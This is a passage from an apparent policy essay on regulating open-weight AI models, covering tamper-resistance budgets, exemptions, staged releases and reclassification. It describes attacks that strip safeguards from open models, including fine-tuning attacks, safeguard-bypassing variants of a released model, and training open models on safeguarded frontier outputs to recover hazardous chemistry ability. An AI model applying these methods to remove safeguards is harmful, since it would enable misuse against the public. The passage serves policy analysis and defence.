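Measured durability is far below the budget in every row. The best published safeguard withstood about $70 of computing on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so a safeguard would have to withstand 200 to 600 times as much to meet Tier 1 at that size. The $70 covers only the computing for an attack that failed, so breaking the safeguard could cost more, but the re-test by Rosati and colleagues suggests that a better attack could cost less.

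Larger models are more likely to pass Tier 1. With *k* between 0.9 and 1.5, roughly the range measured for filtering, an attack that costs $70 on a 7-billion-parameter model would cost between $4,400 and $70,000 on a 700-billion-parameter model. A filtered model of that size might pass, if a trend from much smaller models held over a hundredfold increase. It would fail Tier 2 even if the attack cost $70,000.

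No plausible improvement in safeguards would allow a Tier 3 release. At the slower rate, removing the safeguard from a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have to take a fifth as much compute as training the model. At the faster rate, it would have to take five times as much, which is impossible. A regulator that wants to stop well-resourced attackers for three years should say openly that it is prohibiting such releases, rather than present the prohibition as a test that someone might pass.

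Each tier's attack budget should be a realistic estimate of what attackers can spend, although it will be tempting to lower it until some current safeguard can meet it. A $50 budget for Tier 2 would let developers release models with a certificate of durability, but the certified safeguards would not stop anyone who could afford a laboratory. If a regulator decides that the benefits of open release justify that risk, it can raise the danger threshold or exempt the model without changing the budget.

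## Releases below the threshold

Most open-weight models would fall below any danger threshold a regulator is likely to set, so the terms of the exemption would govern most releases. Developers exempt from the tamper-resistance requirement could still have other duties. The regulator would still need evidence that a model is below the threshold and a way to find out if that changes.

### What a developer would still owe

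The main duty would be to test the modified model, with at least a small fine-tuning attack, and record the results. The record should give the date, the attacks and tools, the budget and every score, including those from failed runs. If the model later proves dangerous, an inspector can use the record to judge whether the developer tested honestly. A university with a small model could meet this duty by running a shared set of automated attacks and hazard questions.

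The developer should also publish documentation. Tse and colleagues recommend detailed model cards (summaries of a model's purpose, limits and test results), technical reports and evaluation data. They also want developers to disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether safety monitors inspect that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. This documentation would fill the gap that the EU's AI Act leaves for models below its compute threshold.

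Baseline safety training and filters are worth requiring even though attackers can remove them, because they protect people who never modify the model. A regulator should judge these measures by how the unmodified model behaves and ignore them when deciding whether the model is below the threshold.

Finally, the developer would have to test again after a material change, as Tse and colleagues recommend. They count a new release mode as a material change, so a developer that had tested a model as a hosted service would need new tests before publishing the model's weights.

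Each variant of a model also needs its own test. In benchmark results that the French developer Mistral published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 Flash scored lower than GLM-5.3 on a coding test (14% against 18%) but higher on a cybersecurity index (50% against 36%). A developer that tested only GLM-5.3 because it was better at coding would have missed Flash's higher cybersecurity score.

A company other than the original developer may make the material change. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats a company that modifies a model as its provider once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A durability law could use the same rule to decide who must retest a stronger derivative. The rule would do little about anonymous modifiers, so the original developer has to test modified versions before release.

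### Matching the effort to the frontier

Tse and colleagues would adjust the effort to a model's distance from the best closed models:

| Position of the open model | Effort |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with it | Standard evaluations and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-source community |

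The scale has no row for a model slightly behind the frontier, where the leading open models have recently been. A regulator would have to define "well below" in points or months.

The position also depends on the test. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work, on 1 December 2026. The announcement by Amazon (2026) compares it with other open and closed models:

| Test | Ergo | Best closed model in the comparison |
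|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74% | 75% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 46% | 65% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21% | 70% |

Ergo matches the frontier closed models on the first test and falls well below them on the last. None of the three tests measures a hazard, so the results can't be used to determine how much safety testing Ergo needs. A regulator using this scale should measure a model's distance from the frontier separately in each hazard domain, with the model's safeguards removed.

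### Inkling and marginal risk

Thinking Machines gave an unusually full account of its decision to publish Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Its internal tests had three parts. The first measured what the models knew about weapons and cyberattacks and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered many kinds of harmful requests, including tasks in which the model used tools. The third mixed harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

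Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules for the model's behaviour. Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or eating disorders.

Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and these gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, because people could already download models as strong or stronger and defenders already had to deal with them. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful ability easier to use, which a comparison of test scores could miss.

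This is a good model for the duties of an exempt developer, with some gaps. Thinking Machines describes the results as "in line with" or "comparable to" those of other models but gives no scores, so a later tester cannot tell whether the comparison still holds. It also describes training the models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking. Testing after compliance training alone probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve.

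A finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities depends on other companies' models, which may themselves be above a fixed danger threshold. Thinking Machines calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". Under the proposed rule, Inkling's developer would also have to show that the modified versions of Inkling scored below the threshold.

### GLM-5.3, Large 4 and staged release

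Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, including through an API, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues, who describe the release, do not say how long each stage lasted, what the results were, or what result would have stopped the release.

Whether a staged release helps depends on those details. Vetted partners can find dangerous abilities and start repairing vulnerable systems, but they learn little about tampering unless they can modify the model. A company can let them do so by hosting fine-tuning on its own servers, where it can monitor users and withdraw access. Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights, and says a staged release need not end in open weights.

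Casper mentions another intermediate option, in which the developer publishes some layers of a model and keeps the rest on its own servers. Researchers still have to make this secure, efficient and competitive.

Mistral also hosted Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, before releasing its weights. It opened a public preview on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

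Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral also reports large improvements in defensive cybersecurity. A government tester who examined only the first preview would have tested a weaker model than the one Mistral published. A retesting rule should therefore require the developer to freeze the weights before the final tests, and to repeat the relevant tests if it trains the model further.

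Mistral reports that the final version refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused about 51%. This difference matters for casual users of the unmodified models, but it doesn't show how either model would respond after someone modifies its weights.

A better argument for Large 4's release is that it was not the strongest open model in cybersecurity. On an index of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, it scored 51%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%. This supports a finding of low marginal risk in that field. A regulator would still want scores for all three models after fine-tuning, which may improve some more than others.

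Large 4 also shows how a model near the open frontier can fall below a compute threshold. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, or about 5.8 million chip-hours. That is about 8 × 10²⁴ operations at the chip speed assumed for Model M, or about 4 × 10²⁵ if the chips ran five times as fast. Both estimates are below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the bill probably would not require Mistral to publish even a basic report.

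### Ergo's licence

Amazon deals with modified versions of Ergo partly through its licence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, reports that users may fine-tune, change and sell the model but may not deliberately bypass its safeguards. One day after the release, versions that bypassed the safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face. Anyone who uses them breaks the licence, but Amazon would have to find these users to enforce it.

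Amazon's general safety policy, the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, goes further than the licence. It calls for "maximal capability evaluations" of new frontier models before deployment, to find the limits of their dangerous abilities. A separate evaluation checks whether the safeguards are adequate. Amazon also promises to retest deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully improve them. For an open model, a maximal capability evaluation has to include what fine-tuning can add.

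Ergo's general ability is a reason to make such a result public. It scored 65% on Amazon's private set of software tasks, compared with 55% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. AISI had singled out GPT-5.5 as one of two models with jumps in cyber ability. But the score does not show that Ergo is dangerous, because a model can be good at writing software without being good at attacking it.

### Open releases in November 2025

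Releasing weights without durable safeguards was normal practice in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, compared eight developers. Seven had published the weights of at least one model, and the institute recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven. The eighth, Anthropic, had kept its weights private.

Meta, DeepSeek and Z.AI had published the weights of their frontier models, while OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had published only those of weaker models. The comparison does not show how many of these models needed durable safeguards. It gives OpenAI's gpt-oss the same entry as the others, although OpenAI had attacked the model and found it below the High threshold. Many of the seven companies' models might have qualified for an exemption, but a regulator would have needed tests of the modified weights to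 know which.

### Crossing the threshold after release

A model exempted for testing below the threshold can later cross it, even if the original test was sound, because users can connect the model to better software or train it on better data. Some of that data can come from closed models with good safeguards.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on safeguarded frontier models' answers to requests that were not dangerous in themselves. In hazardous chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap in ability between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The effect grew with the frontier model's ability and the amount of training data.

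Let *S* be the open model's score, *F* the unrestricted frontier model's score and *q* the share of the gap that training recovers. The new score is:

*S* + *q* × (*F* − *S*)

Suppose *S* is 55, *q* is 0.4 and the danger threshold is 70. If the frontier model scores 85, the open model rises to 67 and stays below the threshold. If another company then improves the frontier score to 95, the open model rises to 71 and crosses the threshold. The 40% figure comes from one field and may not hold in others.

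Filters on a closed model's answers do little to prevent this, since each answer looks harmless on its own. Licence terms may not help either. Cornelißen notes that Ergo's licence has no rule about training other models on Ergo's answers.

A regulator can deal with part of the problem at the first test by letting testers buy answers from any model an attacker could use. That covers the frontier models available on the day of the test. To cover later ones, the regulator can require more distance from the threshold. If better tools and data add *g* points a year, and the exemption should remain sound for *t* years, the model qualifies when:

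*S* + *g* × *t* < *T*

With a threshold of 70 and a gain *g* of 8 points a year, a two-year exemption requires a score below 54. A model that scores 66 would reach the threshold in six months. This 16-point allowance is separate from any safety margin for weak testing. Nobody knows *g* for future years, but a regulator could estimate it by testing a few older open models each year with the latest tools.

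The exemption should also have an expiry date. Expiry would not recall existing copies, but the developer would need a new test before continuing to offer the official download, hosting the model or publishing an updated version. At the $500,000 assumed earlier, a new test would be a modest burden for a large company.

Developers can fairly object that they would be paying to retest models that hardly anyone uses. Some small laboratories will also have closed by the time a retest is due. The regulator could require developers to retest only widely downloaded models, and run the tests itself when the developer no longer exists.

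### Small increases that add up

Comparing each release with earlier ones can allow open models to become dangerous through a series of small increases. Suppose a regulator ignores any rise of less than 5 points over the best existing open model. Five successive releases that each add 4 points would take open models from 50 to the danger threshold of 70, and none would fail. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different release threshold.

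Measurement error makes the rise in scores easier to miss. A score on a 70-task test can have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores from separate sets of tasks then has a margin of about 17. A developer could honestly report no significant increase when the true rise was 10 points. The developer should instead have to show that any rise is smaller than the permitted amount, which requires a larger test or a comparison on the same tasks.

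A fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses, solves the main problem. In the example, the second release is already 8 points above a fixed baseline of 50 and needs closer examination.

The drawback is that a fixed baseline ignores substitutes, so a regulator could deny people a cheaper or better model while preventing little harm.

A regulator can use both comparisons for different purposes. The fixed baseline, or a fixed danger threshold, should decide whether a model is exempt. Marginal risk can then affect the requirements for models above the threshold, for example by shortening the period their safeguards must last. A developer asking for that concession should have to name the substitute and show that it is equally capable after modification, equally easy to run and still available. A model that needs a fraction of its predecessor's computing power can add risk even at the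 same score, because more people can use it.

### Harms outside the thresholds

Thresholds for catastrophe do not address some of the worst harms that open models already cause. Casper said in late 2025 that sexual deepfakes, including images of children, were one of the first areas in which AI was having widespread and devastating effects. He cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. It had found that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where no one is likely to moderate or detect what they make.

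These models need no skill in virology or hacking to do harm, and an image generator can do great harm at a small fraction of the size of a leading language model. Lowering the catastrophe threshold would therefore be the wrong remedy, because it would cover many harmless language models and still test for the wrong abilities.

Separate rules can apply to models of any size. A legislature can make it a crime to create abuse images with AI or to distribute a model adapted for that purpose. It can require hosting sites to remove such models and developers of image generators to keep abuse material out of their training data. It could also require a durability test specifically for the ability to generate abuse images, with its own attack budget. Fine-tuning would remain a weakness, because an offender who already has illegal images can use them as training data. The law can be more effective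 against people who publish adapted models, since each may supply many others.

Hateful content is a harder case. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that open models appear to have laxer guardrails than closed ones, and that they are typically smaller and suit personal devices. Countries disagree about which hateful speech should be illegal, and much of it is easy to write without AI. A durability requirement would burden developers heavily here and prevent little harm. Requiring baseline safety training and published test results would be more proportionate, because businesses and schools could then choose a model that behaves acceptably by default.

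### When a released model is reclassified

If new evidence puts a published model above the danger threshold, the developer can remove the official download, stop hosting the model and withhold updates that would make it more capable. As Tse and colleagues recognise, any further response has to come mainly from others, particularly hosting platforms and the companies that run models for customers.

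A platform can remove the model and search for copies under other names. Researchers have developed methods to infer which base model a variant came from, and watermarks that can survive some changes to the weights. Someone who knows about these techniques can defeat them with some effort, but the techniques would still identify many copies posted by careless uploaders, including those who dropped the original use restrictions.

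Cloud companies have more influence over very large models. Cornelißen reports that the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's latest data-centre chips, depending on the type. Most people would have to rent that hardware, so a cloud company that checks its customers' identities could refuse to run a reclassified model of this size. Such a refusal would have almost no effect on the use of a small model that runs on a laptop.

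Developers of closed models can see what kinds of misuse people attempt on similar systems, and Tse and colleagues suggest using this as an indirect sign of what users of downloaded models may be doing. The regulator can pass these warnings to the people who can reduce the harm, such as software companies with flaws to repair or DNA suppliers that need to screen for new sequences.

Publicly announcing that a model is dangerous shows attackers which one to download, so the regulator should normally first warn platforms, cloud companies and defenders privately, give them a short time to act, and then publish the reclassification without the details of the attack. It should also stop accepting that model as a baseline for exempting others. Otherwise one mistaken exemption would justify later releases with the same dangerous ability.
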